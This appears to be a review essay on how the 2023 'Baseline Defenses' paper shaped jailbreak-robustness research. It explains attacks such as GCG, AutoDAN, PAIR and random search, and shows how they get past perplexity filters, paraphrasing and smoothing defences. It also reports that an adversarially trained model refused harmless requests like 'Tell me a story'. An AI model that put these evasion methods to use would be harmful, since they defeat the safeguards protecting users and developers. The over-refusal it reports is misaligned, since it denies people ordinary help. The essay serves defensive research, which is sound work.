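# The Influence of Neel Jain's "Baseline Defenses" Paper on Jailbreak-Robustness Research

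## The September 2023 paper and its findings

Chatbot developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help breaking into a computer network. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model answer anyway. Until the middle of 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by hand, and writing a good one took patience. That July, researchers showed that an automatic search could find them. In September, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four simple defences against the new attack in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023): a filter for improbable text, a second model that rewords each prompt, an unusual way of cutting the prompt into pieces, and extra training on harmful requests.

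The paper has ten authors. Neel Jain was a doctoral student at the University of Maryland under Tom Goldstein, the last author, and all the others worked there too except Micah Goldblum. Goldblum had left Maryland with a doctorate in mathematics, and Goldblum (2025) lists a postdoctoral post at New York University from September 2021 to June 2024. Some of the group's work was in computer vision (the University of Maryland page for Goldstein's group describes one co-author, Aniruddha Saha, as a postdoc in robust computer vision), and the paper repeatedly compares attacks on images with attacks on text. Jain had also worked on attacks, and Jain's CV includes an earlier paper on PEZ, a program that automatically searches for effective prompts.

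The paper seems never to have appeared in a conference or a journal. The bibliography dblp lists it only as an arXiv preprint, and Jain's own *Papers* list labels it "arXiv" but names conferences for several nearby entries. Jain (2026) also covers the subject in a doctoral dissertation, *Designing and Evaluating Capable, Safe, and Trustworthy Generative AI Systems*, defended at Maryland in April 2026, which includes a series of defences against this kind of automatic search. Despite the lack of a venue, the paper had over 500 citations by October 2025, according to Jain.

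### The attack

The work was prompted by Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack that Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). GCG adds a short string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of a harmful request. It searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing, since a model that has started to comply tends to continue. The search requires access to the model's internals because it uses gradients, the same mathematical signal that developers use in training, to estimate which tokens are worth trying. The resulting string usually looks like gibberish.

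A suffix tuned to each request got harmful answers to 99 of 100 harmful requests on Vicuna-7B, a small open chatbot, and to 56 of 100 on Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. This share is called the attack success rate. In the same test, PEZ, the Maryland group's own program, had a rate of 11% on Vicuna and 0% on Llama-2, so Jain and several co-authors knew from experience how hard it is to search through text.

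Suffixes tuned on open models also worked on closed ones. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes per request and counted a success if any of them worked. By this measure, the attack succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 46.9% to GPT-4, but only 2.1% to Claude 2.

Zou and colleagues were pessimistic about defences. They noted that practitioners in computer vision almost never use the best ones, which are slow, make the model worse at its ordinary tasks and stop only a narrow class of attack. They left open whether the same would be true of language models.

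Research on image classifiers had already produced three broad families of defence: detecting the attack, cleaning up the input before it reaches the model, and training the model to withstand the attack. Jain and colleagues at Maryland adapted these to text rather than trying to invent a new defence. They built a simple version of detection and of training, and two of input cleaning, then measured how well each one worked.

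### What the attacker can see and afford

Any claim that a defence works depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. Vision researchers usually assume that the attacker can alter the whole image, but only slightly. It is unclear how that limit would apply to a chatbot, whose user can type anything.

Jain and colleagues proposed limiting attackers by the computation they use rather than by the size of the change they make. A GCG attack took 513,000 model evaluations, the product of hundreds of rounds of search, hundreds of candidates in each round and two models to test them on, whereas an attack on an image classifier can succeed after a single gradient evaluation. A limit on computation also indirectly limits the length of the suffix. Allowing a bigger change to an image can only help the attacker, but a longer suffix may be no better than a short one, because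 every extra token multiplies the number of possible strings while the attacker can still test only a limited number of them.

This argument is weaker than it looks because the attacker only has to run the search once. Zou and colleagues tuned a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones, where it succeeded on 98% with Vicuna and 84% with Llama-2. Spread over enough requests, half a million evaluations amount to very little computation per harmful answer. The burden is much greater for a defender who wants to train a model against GCG, because that requires running the search repeatedly.

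Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting the attacker can see the model and the defence in full, while in the gray-box setting key parts, such as the parameters of a filter, stay secret. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Vision researchers had come to treat white-box adaptive attacks as the proper test after a series of papers in which these attacks broke promising defences.

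Jain and colleagues ran some white-box tests, but they thought the gray-box setting was the realistic one for industry. They gave the examples of Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID, which get much of their security from keeping their parameters secret. Vision researchers see little value in a defence that fails white-box tests, and Jain and colleagues argued that this is because researchers can learn nothing more about images from it. They thought there was still plenty to learn about text, so a text defence with known weaknesses could be worth studying.

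Keeping GPT-3.5's parameters secret did not protect it from adversarial suffixes developed on Vicuna. A secret filter or rewording model might hold up better, since an attacker would have to get past both it and the chatbot at once, but nobody had shown that in September 2023.

### Four defences and what they cost

Following Zou and colleagues, the Maryland group counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of about thirty stock phrases, such as "I cannot" or "I apologize". This measure is crude, so the percentages that follow are rough. A useless, rambling answer counts as a success, while a fully compliant one that includes the word "illegal" counts as a refusal. To measure how much the defenses worsened answers for ordinary users, the group mostly relied on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to everyday instructions against those of an older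 OpenAI model.

**The perplexity filter.** Perplexity measures how unlikely a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the formula is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [ ln p(x₁) + ln p(x₂ | x₁) + … + ln p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁) ] )

Each p is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The surprise at that token, measured in nats, is −ln p, which grows as the token becomes less likely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise over the text. Gibberish has a higher perplexity than fluent prose, and a perplexity filter flags any prompt whose score exceeds a threshold.

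In a hypothetical prompt, a harmful request of 20 tokens has an average surprise of 3 nats per token, and the gibberish suffix that follows has 10 tokens with an average of 9. The whole prompt averages (20 × 3 + 10 × 9) / 30 = 5 nats, for a perplexity of about 148, while the suffix alone has a perplexity of about 8,100. With the threshold at 1,000, a filter that scores the whole prompt lets it through because the readable request lowers the average. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately, so it flags the prompt when a stretch consists mostly of suffix tokens.

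The filters caught essentially all real GCG prompts, but they also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts. At that rate, a service that receives a million innocent prompts a day would block 60,000 to 90,000 of them.

Alon and Kamfonas (2023) published the same idea a few days earlier, posting *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* on 27 August. They measured the perplexity of requests with and without adversarial suffixes, and nearly 90% of those with a suffix scored above 1,000. Their November revision also discussed false alarms and reported that the detector failed on jailbreaks written by people, as one would expect, since these are ordinary prose. The revision summarizes the Maryland results, but the two projects developed in parallel.

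In the **paraphrase** defense, another model rewords the prompt before it reaches the protected model. The rewording is meant to preserve the meaning of the request and remove the meaningless suffix. Jain and colleagues used ChatGPT to paraphrase the prompts, and it usually did both. The attack success rates were as follows.

| Protected model | No attack | GCG | GCG, with paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
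| Vicuna-7B | 5% | 79% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 31% | 96% | 33% |
| Alpaca-7B | 95% | 96% | 88% |

Paraphrasing appears to work very well on Vicuna, moderately on Guanaco and hardly at all on Alpaca (last column), partly because the models differed in how often they answered harmful requests without an attack (first column). Guanaco already answered 31% of them, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the increase caused by GCG. Alpaca already answered 95%, so it had almost no refusal behaviour for GCG to break or paraphrasing to restore. The small drop to 88% came from ChatGPT, which sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful prompt. "Baseline Defenses" describes this as a possible second benefit, because an attack then has to get past the safety training of two models.

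Rewording the prompts reduced the number of successful attacks on Vicuna from 74 to 5, and no attack that had failed before succeeded afterward. Answer quality also fell, by about 10% for Vicuna and 15% for Guanaco. Part of this drop may be because ChatGPT sometimes answered a harmless instruction instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. Jain and his colleagues suspected that the loss in quality would grow for prompts that contain worked examples.

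**Retokenization** is a gentler defense that leaves the text unchanged but splits it into smaller tokens than usual, so that "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". If GCG depends on an exact combination of tokens, splitting them should break the attack. Models should still be able to read ordinary text, since they see plenty of misspelt and broken-up words in training.

At its best setting, the defense reduced GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not reduce it on Falcon, which has a different vocabulary. The defense also lowered AlpacaEval scores from 54 to 48 for Vicuna and from 53 to 49 for Guanaco, and made prompts take up more of the model's context window.

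Oddly, retokenization also made some harmful requests more likely to succeed when no attack was attached. On Vicuna, the success rate rose from 6% to 11%. Jain and his coauthors read the answers and found them coherent, a necessary check because any answer that lacked certain phrases counted as a success, even nonsense. Their explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in their normal tokenization, and the model refuses less reliably when the tokens look strange. They suggested retokenizing text during fine-tuning as well, so that the model would learn to refuse these versions too, but did not try it.

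Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them, was the preferred defence for image classifiers. The usual procedure generates new attacks at every step of training, using fewer than ten gradient steps for each. A single GCG string could take hours to generate, even on several graphics processors, so the Maryland group instead used harmful prompts that human testers had written for an earlier study at the AI company Anthropic. They mixed these into the instruction data at a rate of one in five and trained the model to refuse them.

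This training had almost no effect. GCG attacks still succeeded 95% to 96% of the time. Even without an attack, the trained models answered 94% of harmful requests, or 89% when the group applied the training to a finished Alpaca model. In a harsher version, which also pushed the model away from the harmful answers in the data, the model replied to most instructions by repeating "cannot" or "harm". With fewer harmful prompts in the mix, it still got stuck on a single token.

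The experiment shows that a low-compute substitute for adversarial training was not good enough for these models at this scale. It does not show whether adversarial training itself would work. The models never saw a GCG suffix in training, and "Baseline Defenses" says that the outcome may not be surprising. The models also had not learned to refuse plain harmful requests, an easier task than resisting GCG suffixes.

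### Attacks on the defences

The obvious way to evade a perplexity filter is to find a suffix that jailbreaks the model and also reads as likely text. Jain and colleagues changed the GCG search to optimize for both, but the modified search mostly failed to find such suffixes. They offered two possible reasons: searching through discrete tokens is already hard, and a short suffix may not leave enough freedom to meet both goals.

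An attack variant with a 10-token suffix reached 52% success and got past the windowed filter 32% of the time. At most 32% of prompts did both, and the result varied greatly with suffix and window length. Still, an attacker who can keep trying doesn't need to succeed most of the time. The filter caught essentially every prompt from attackers who didn't know about it, but it let through about a third from an attacker who did, even with a tool that wasn't designed to evade it.

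Jain et al. described a two-stage attack on the paraphrase defence. The attacker first finds a prompt that jailbreaks the protected model, then finds a second prompt that makes the paraphraser write out the first. In one example, with full access to an open model used as the paraphraser, they got it to reproduce a 10-token adversarial suffix exactly. A single example doesn't establish a success rate, but it does show that the defence has no principled protection in the white-box setting, where they said existing tools seemed sufficient for the attack. They expected the attack to be harder against a secret paraphraser, and left that for others to test.

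Jain and colleagues tested retokenization less thoroughly than the other defences, using an attack string made only of single characters, which leaves very little to split. With the defence on, this attack succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, compared with 52% for ordinary GCG, and the two performed about the same on Guanaco and Falcon. The researchers had not tuned the string with the defence running, so an attacker who did so might have had more success.

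"Baseline Defenses" is optimistic overall by the standards of the field. Filtering and preprocessing had worked much better for text than for images, and adaptive attacks had proved difficult. This optimism rests entirely on the claim that searching through text is slow and inefficient, as Jain and his colleagues recognised. Four of their five closing questions largely assume that difficulty. Which defences can a company deploy reliably with little harm to ordinary use? If an attacker develops an adaptive attack on a stand-in system, will it transfer to the real one when parts of that system are secret? Is there a computationally practical approximation that would make adversarial training succeed? Could someone prove that any attack on a given defence needs a minimum amount of computation, so that safety would rest on that known minimum?

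The fifth question, which Jain and colleagues called the most important, was whether anyone could build much better optimizers for text. If so, language models would be in much the same position as image classifiers, where simple attacks quickly break elaborate defences. "Baseline Defenses" said that the weakness of the existing tools "may rapidly change in the future", but also that it may not.

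## Late 2023: readable jailbreaks and randomized smoothing

Jain and colleagues worried most about better optimizers for text, and one appeared the following month. In *AutoDAN*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an attack whose suffixes read like ordinary English and still jailbreak the model. Responding directly to Jain and colleagues, they cite the failed attempt to make GCG suffixes fluent, explain why it failed and design their attack around that explanation. A second team gave a different attack the same name in the same month, so the two are called AutoDAN (Zhu) and AutoDAN (Liu) here, after their first authors.

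### Writing the suffix from left to right

GCG fixes the suffix's length in advance and then swaps tokens anywhere inside it. This approach suits images, where changing one pixel leaves the rest unchanged. In a sentence, changing an early word alters which later words make sense, so a swap that helps the jailbreak tends to make the text after it less fluent. Zhu and colleagues point to a second difficulty, that some positions allow far more natural choices than others. Many words read naturally after "by", but almost nothing except "ing" does after "by inject".

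AutoDAN (Zhu) instead writes the suffix one token at a time, as a chatbot writes its answers. Tokens already chosen stay fixed, so each new one only has to fit the text before it. AutoDAN scores candidate tokens on how natural they sound and how far they push the model towards agreeing. If only one token sounds natural, it picks that one, and it uses the second score to choose among tokens that sound equally natural. The suffix can also keep growing, which addresses Jain and colleagues' suspicion that a short suffix leaves too little freedom. Like GCG, the attack needs full access to a model.

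To test it, Zhu and colleagues built a perplexity filter and set its threshold to flag 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts. They compared their attack with GCG and with a version of GCG that also optimizes for fluency, the approach that had mostly failed in September.

| Attack on Vicuna-7B | Suffix perplexity | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96% | 0% |
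| GCG with fluency term | 1,143 | 87% | 21% |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 12 | 88% | 88% |

The median perplexity of the ordinary prompts was 126, so the attack suffixes were more predictable than what people typically type. The filter would have had to reject over 90% of ordinary prompts to push the attack's success rate below 60%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no perplexity filter can stop the attack, which is true of filters that only reject improbable text. But by the same figures, fewer than one in ten ordinary prompts is as predictable as a typical AutoDAN (Zhu) suffix, so a filter that also rejected unusually predictable text might catch many of the suffixes. An attacker who knew about such a filter could presumably aim for average predictability instead.

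The readable suffixes also transferred better to other models. Tuned on Vicuna alone, they jailbroke GPT-3.5 on 66% of requests and GPT-4 on 29%, compared with 17% and 0% for GCG suffixes tuned the same way. Many used tricks common in hand-written jailbreaks, such as setting the request in a fictional world, although nobody had given the program any examples. These percentages come from either the usual check for stock refusal phrases or a GPT-4 judge. When the team labelled 600 answers by hand, they found that the phrase check overstated success by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

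On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has stronger safety training, the tradeoff between attack success and low perplexity returned. AutoDAN (Zhu) succeeded on 35% of new requests, three times GCG's rate, but the average perplexity of its suffixes rose to about 770. When Zhu and colleagues gave fluency more weight, perplexity dropped to around 200 and success to about 10%.

The September finding therefore held longer for Llama-2 than for Vicuna. Zhou, Huang and colleagues released *Don't Say No* in April 2024, and in a revision that cites work from that August they still wrote that nobody could get low perplexity and a successful jailbreak together, "at least for well-aligned models like the Llama-2 family". They left Llama out of their experiments with AutoDAN (Zhu) because the attack appeared to fail there. They lowered the average perplexity of their Llama-2 attack prompts from about 9,800 to 790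 by padding them with ordinary text, but that helps only against a filter that averages over the whole prompt, not against a windowed one.

### Readable jailbreaks without token search

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, used a different method to produce readable jailbreaks. Their program starts from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand and improves them with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the variants that work best, recombines them and repeats. The results are readable because the starting prompts are. They explicitly aimed for stealth, and a perplexity filter is an obvious defense to evade, but their method does not build on the September experiments or try to repair GCG's search. It looks like parallel work on the same problem rather than a response to "Baseline Defenses".

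AutoDAN (Liu) needs hand-written material to start from, while AutoDAN (Zhu) needs none. Zhu and colleagues suspected that this requirement limits the variety of Liu's prompts, but they conceded that genetic attacks of this kind do much better on Llama-2 than their own. Liu and colleagues report, however, that the genetic algorithm performs poorly when Llama-2 has a robust system prompt.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), also from that October, introduced PAIR, which undercuts the reasoning in "Baseline Defenses" more than either of the other two attacks. PAIR has one language model attack another. The attacker proposes a prompt, the target answers, a third model judges the answer, and the attacker revises its prompt based on the result. PAIR only needs to be able to chat with the target. It often succeeds within twenty queries,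 and it can run on an ordinary processor, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), which reprints the paper.

PAIR avoids the token search, whose heavy use of compute had made Jain and colleagues optimistic about defenses. It has a language model write the jailbreak prompts instead, so they are fluent without any added constraint. It worked on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Gemini-Pro but struggled against Llama-2 and the first two generations of Claude, and someone has to write the attacker model's instructions by hand. PAIR, too, seems to be parallel work rather than a response to "Baseline Defenses", since it was promoted for its speed and for needing only black-box access, with fluency as a by-product.

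### SmoothLLM: a vote among altered copies

All four authors of Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, also worked on PAIR, and they released this defence in the same month. It uses the brittleness of GCG suffixes, which often stop working when a few characters change. The defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a small share of the characters in each at random. The defence does not know where a suffix might be, so it alters the whole prompt.
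2. Run the protected model on every copy.
3. Judge whether each answer is a jailbreak.
4. If more than half of the answers are jailbreaks, return one of those. Otherwise, return one of the others.

This is a form of randomized smoothing, which vision researchers had developed years earlier. They add noise to many copies of an image and take the most common label, so a small malicious change has little effect on the outcome.

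How well the vote works depends on α, the probability that a single altered copy defeats the attack. With ten copies, the defence wins if at least five copies defeat the attack, because a tie counts in its favour. If the copies are independent, the probability of that is

P = Σ (t = 5 to 10) C(10, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)¹⁰⁻ᵗ

where C(10, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of ten. For α = 0.8, the defence succeeds about 99% of the time. For α = 0.5 it succeeds about 62% of the time, and for α = 0.2 only about 3%.

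Voting amplifies whatever a single altered copy tends to do. If one copy usually stops the attack, ten copies nearly always stop it, but if one copy stops it only a fifth of the time, voting works less well than using a single copy, and adding more copies makes the defense even weaker.

This is why smoothing works better against gibberish than against readable prompts. Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix stops working once a certain number of its characters have changed. Their average attack prompt for Llama-2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. If such a suffix fails once five of its characters change, altering 5% of the prompt, or eight characters, breaks it about half the time, so α is about 0.5. Altering 10%, or sixteen characters, raises α to about 0.99. A jailbreak written as a story has no such threshold, because the model will usually still follow a story with a few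 misspelt words.

Without a defence, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama-2. With more than six copies and randomly replaced characters, both rates fell below 1%. Two copies lowered Vicuna's rate to between 14% and 40%, depending on the kind of alteration. Heavier alteration did not always lower the measured rate, because a model may reply that the question makes no sense, and the stock-phrase check counts that reply as a jailbreak.

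A June 2024 revision added a comparison with other defences on four models. Against GCG, SmoothLLM had no advantage over the plain perplexity filter, with average attack success rates of 0.75% and 0.5% respectively. Against PAIR, SmoothLLM did better, cutting the average success rate by 60%, from 53% to 21%, while the filter cut it by 32%, to 36%. Nearly all of the filter's reduction came from GPT-3.5, so its average overstates its effect on the other models. On Vicuna, the filter lowered PAIR's success rate only from 82% to 81%, while SmoothLLM lowered it to 47%. Roughly half of the requests still got through SmoothLLM, about what one would expect from a method that relies on attacks being brittle.

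Robey and colleagues also attacked their own defence, SmoothLLM. GCG relies on gradients, which can't be calculated through SmoothLLM's random changes and yes-or-no vote. They therefore tuned suffixes against a stand-in that alters tokens instead of characters, then tried those suffixes on SmoothLLM. The suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. This test was reasonable but mild, because it covers only attackers who use GCG, and PAIR had just shown that attacks can work without gradients. Vision researchers had also learned that a defence can look strong merely because attackers can't use its gradients.

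Smoothing also requires N runs of the model for every prompt, harmless or not. Robey and colleagues argue that this is trivial next to the 256,000 queries behind a GCG suffix, but it is much less so next to the twenty or so that PAIR needs. Smoothing makes answers worse as well: on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, altering 5% of the characters in the gentlest way lowered Vicuna's score from 77% to 72% and Llama-2's from 77% to 70%. Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids such losses by answering the unaltered prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. Taken literally, that rule would have the model answer a GCG prompt with its suffix intact just after the vote had neutralized it, so it is hard to see how the variant achieved the low attack rates they report.

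SmoothLLM drew little from "Baseline Defenses". Robey and colleagues call the September paper concurrent work, and their central idea clearly comes from the older smoothing literature. They describe the fragility of the suffixes as "previously unobserved", which is slightly overstated, because retokenization in "Baseline Defenses" had relied on much the same weakness a month earlier, with a single copy and no vote. The vote and the character-level changes were new. The influence is clearest in the later comparison, which includes the perplexity filter and takes its threshold rule from Jain and colleagues.

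### Smoothing over meaning

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random typos with rewrites that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations. It is more closely linked to "Baseline Defenses" than SmoothLLM is, because a vote over paraphrases is the paraphrase defence run several times. Ji and colleagues use the original paraphrase defence as a baseline. SmoothLLM's four authors are all on the team.

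They also trained a small network to choose how to rewrite each prompt. It learned to summarize suspicious prompts, since summarizing can remove a fictional frame, and to make only light corrections to harmless ones. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-13B for attacks prepared without knowledge of the defence, and the AlpacaEval score for ordinary answers.

| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN (Liu) | AlpacaEval |
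|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 87 |
| One paraphrase | 20% | 36% | 50% | 72 |
| SmoothLLM, replaced characters | 0% | 46% | 56% | 59 |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 76 |
| Vote, with rewrites chosen for each prompt | 2% | 20% | 26% | 84 |

Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so small differences mean little. Still, the old paraphrase defence did at least as well as SmoothLLM against both readable attacks, did less damage to ordinary answers and needed one rewrite instead of many runs. Voting over paraphrases added almost nothing against readable prompts. Even on GCG it helped less than the formula implies. If each paraphrase independently stopped 80% of attacks, a vote over ten would stop nearly all of them, but the measured rate was 88%. This is probably because α varies between prompts, and voting doesn't stop the ones that survive repeated paraphrasing.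 Most of the improvement came from choosing the right rewrite, but the network that chooses it was trained on GCG and PAIR prompts, so its result on AutoDAN (Liu) is the cleaner test.

Ji and colleagues then ran the attacks directly against the defended models. PAIR succeeded on 76% of requests to undefended Vicuna and on 70% with the paraphrase defence in place, even though the attacker saw only the answers and never the paraphraser. This result is fairly discouraging for the hope that Jain and colleagues had placed in a secret paraphraser. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate to 48% at best, and the learned mix of rewrites cut it to 34%. AutoDAN (Liu) succeeded 90% of the time without a defence, 60% with the paraphrase defence and 42% with the learned mix.

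When Ji and colleagues had Vicuna paraphrase 100 GCG prompts, the supposedly meaningless suffix disappeared in only 17. In the other 83 it became a readable instruction, such as to answer in Korean or as computer code. Human evaluators who saw an answer and two such paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least some of the gibberish seems to carry instructions that affect the model's output but are unreadable to people, much like the tricks that AutoDAN (Zhu) writes in plain English.

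In 2025 Hase and colleagues proposed smoothed embeddings, a defence that adds random noise to the vectors representing the text rather than to the text itself. It aims to preserve more of the prompt's meaning than scrambling characters does, and it combines the noisy copies at every token of the answer instead of voting on finished answers.

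## From 2024: a standard baseline, and a second attempt at adversarial training

In 2024 the perplexity filter became a standard baseline for testing jailbreaks. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) released *JailbreakBench*, a shared test with 100 harmful requests, a harmless request on the same topic as each, an archive of attack prompts, and code for five baseline defences. One is the perplexity filter, which they credit to Jain and colleagues and run with Llama-2-7B as the model that measures perplexity. The others are SmoothLLM, Erase-and-Check (explained below), a defence that swaps some words for synonyms, and one that deletes words missing from an English dictionary. The five do not include paraphrasing or retokenization. The code lets anyone put the filter in front of a model in a few lines of Python, which probably did much to make it standard.

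The benchmark also replaced the Maryland group's check for stock refusal phrases with Llama-3-70B as the judge. Three experts labelled 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, and Chao and colleagues added 100 harmless examples and compared six automatic judges with the labels. Llama-3-70B agreed with the labels 91% of the time, and the phrase check 56%. The phrase check also counted 64% of the acceptable answers as jailbreaks, but that figure overstates its error on harmful requests, because a third of the examples were harmless and the check counts any helpful answer to a harmless question as a jailbreak.

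### What the filter stops

The table gives attack success rates without the filter and then with it. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues published the random-search attack in April 2024. It puts the request into a fixed, hand-made prompt template and adds a suffix found by random trial. The attack needs the model's token probabilities, but no gradients.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
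|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% → 3% | 3% → 1% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| PAIR | 69% → 69% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 17% | 34% → 30% |
| Random search | 89% → 88% | 90% → 73% | 93% → 61% | 78% → 70% |

The Vicuna column is the most informative. There the filter stops nearly all GCG prompts and almost nothing else. Llama-2 already resisted GCG and PAIR, so the filter had little to block. The GPT columns are hard to interpret because Chao and colleagues saved prompts that had worked on the undefended models and replayed them later, and OpenAI seems to have patched its models in between. The large drop for PAIR on GPT-3.5 may have little to do with perplexity, because deleting non-dictionary words, which hardly changes fluent prose, gave almost the same rate (18%).

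The random-search attack passes the perplexity filter even though its suffix is far from ordinary English. Most of the prompt is a readable template, which probably keeps the average perplexity low.

Erase-and-Check, which Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed in the same month as "Baseline Defenses", deletes tokens from the prompt, up to 20 in this test, and runs a safety classifier on the original and shortened versions. It rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any version. On Vicuna it let through 17% of GCG prompts, none of the PAIR prompts and 24% of the random-search prompts, compared with 4%, 55% and 68% for SmoothLLM. The filter and SmoothLLM did better against gibberish, but Erase-and-Check did much better against readable text, presumably because its classifier checks for harmful content, which a perplexity score does not measure.

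These comparisons are not a hard test of the defences, because nobody adapted the prompts to get past them. Swapping 5% of words for synonyms kept the success rate of every attack on every model to 24% or less, a better result than SmoothLLM's or the filter's. So crude a defence is unlikely to be that strong, and replaying old prompts probably makes any defence that alters them look stronger than it is. Chao and colleagues note that in all these comparisons, replayed prompts can give only a lower bound on how often a determined attacker would succeed.

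They also found that none of the defences made Vicuna or Llama-2 refuse many more of the 100 harmless requests. This is weak reassurance about the false alarms that the Maryland group measured for the filter, because short, well-formed sentences are unlikely to trigger a detector of improbable text.

### Citation as a hurdle

Researchers who propose a new attack now often test it against a perplexity filter or paraphrasing to show that it still works. *LatentBreak* (2025), for example, presents an attack that does well against perplexity-based filters and several other defences. This practice follows from the 2023 results, because an attack that can't get past a filter that takes so little compute is of limited interest.

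However, papers use the phrase "the perplexity filter" for filters that differ in their thresholds, in the models that measure perplexity, and in whether they score the whole prompt or check it in windows. Two papers that both report beating the filter may therefore have beaten different filters.

Papers also differ in whom they credit for the filter. Chao and colleagues name only Jain and colleagues in their list of baselines but cite Alon and Kamfonas beside them elsewhere, and other researchers cite Alon and Kamfonas alone. A count of citations to "Baseline Defenses" therefore misses some uses of the filter and includes many that don't engage with the paper's argument. The more serious problem is that beating the filter on its own shows only that it isn't a complete defence. Jain and colleagues had not said it was, and had offered it as one part of a larger system.

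### Training against a moving attack

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) responded more directly to the paper's negative result on adversarial training. Their paper, *HarmBench*, introduced another large benchmark, with 510 harmful behaviours, 18 attacks and 33 models and defences. They cite the Maryland experiment and accurately describe it as training on a fixed set of harmful prompts, with no attacker adapting to the model. In response, they proposed R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which trains the model against GCG itself.

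The obstacle was cost. A single GCG prompt took them about 20 minutes on an A100, a graphics processor for data centres. R2D2 borrows a shortcut from research on image classifiers: it never starts the search afresh for each batch, but keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and goes on improving them as the model changes. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw eight prompts from the pool.
2. Improve each one with five steps of GCG against the current model.
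3. Train the model on the improved prompts, together with ordinary instruction data.
4. Return the prompts to the pool.

After every 50 steps, the program resets a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied. The quantity that training minimizes is

loss = −log(1 − p(harmful opening | attack)) − log p(refusal | attack) + ordinary instruction loss

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely, the second makes a refusal more likely, and the third is meant to keep the model useful. A full run of 500 steps took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. Finding eight new GCG prompts from scratch at every step would have taken more than 1,300 GPU-hours.

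R2D2 worked against GCG, the attack used in its training. GCG succeeded 5.9% of the time against the model Mazeika and colleagues trained from the Mistral-7B base model, compared with 31.8% against Llama-2-7B-Chat. Every other attack they tried also succeeded less often than it did against Zephyr-7B, a chatbot built on the same base model without R2D2. The gains were smaller for attacks that don't resemble GCG, including PAIR, TAP (a branching variant of PAIR), and Stochastic Few-Shot, in which a language model writes new attack prompts from examples. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that broad robustness may require training on several different kinds of attack.

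Within five months, then, there was a first positive answer to one of the Maryland group's closing questions, whether anyone could find a computationally practical approximation, so the 2023 failure did not rule out adversarial training in general. But the resulting model also refused too much, a problem Jain and colleagues had seen in their harsher experiment. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but complied when they added "Could you please". The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had apparently learned to refuse commands regardless of their content. It also answered harmful requests when they were phrased politely.

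HarmBench's general-performance test missed this. It showed only a modest gap, 6.0 out of 10 against 6.5 for a comparable Mistral chatbot.

### Perturbing numbers instead of words

Xhonneux and colleagues also cite the Maryland experiment, more briefly, as an initial attempt that proved ineffective. They kept R2D2's basic plan but removed the search over words. A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it uses in all later computation. GCG has to test hundreds of candidate tokens at each step, but an attack on embeddings can adjust these numbers continuously, in the direction given by the gradient.

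In continuous adversarial training, the program adds a small vector δᵢ to the embedding of each token in a harmful request. It chooses the vectors to solve

maximize log p(harmful answer | embeddings + δ), with the length of each δᵢ at most ε

and then trains the model to refuse despite them. The limit ε stops the perturbation from swamping the request. Ten gradient steps are enough to find it, much like the attacks used to train image classifiers, so this is close to the standard procedure that Jain and colleagues had judged too expensive for text.

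Updating one R2D2 attack prompt takes 2,570 passes through the model, compared with 20 to find one continuous perturbation. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate a 299-fold reduction over a whole training run. Their estimate assumes 2,000 training steps for R2D2, but Mazeika and colleagues report 500, so about 75-fold may be fairer.

The perturbed numbers usually match no real token, so a user can't type them, and it was unclear whether a model trained on them would resist attacks made of words. It did to a considerable extent. Robustness to GCG, AutoDAN (Liu) and PAIR rose on average for every model tested, though PAIR still often succeeded against two of them. When Xhonneux and colleagues ran one version of the training without perturbations, the model became no more robust. This is a cleaner version of the Maryland experiment, and it suggests that the 2023 attempt fell short because it lacked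 an attack to train on.

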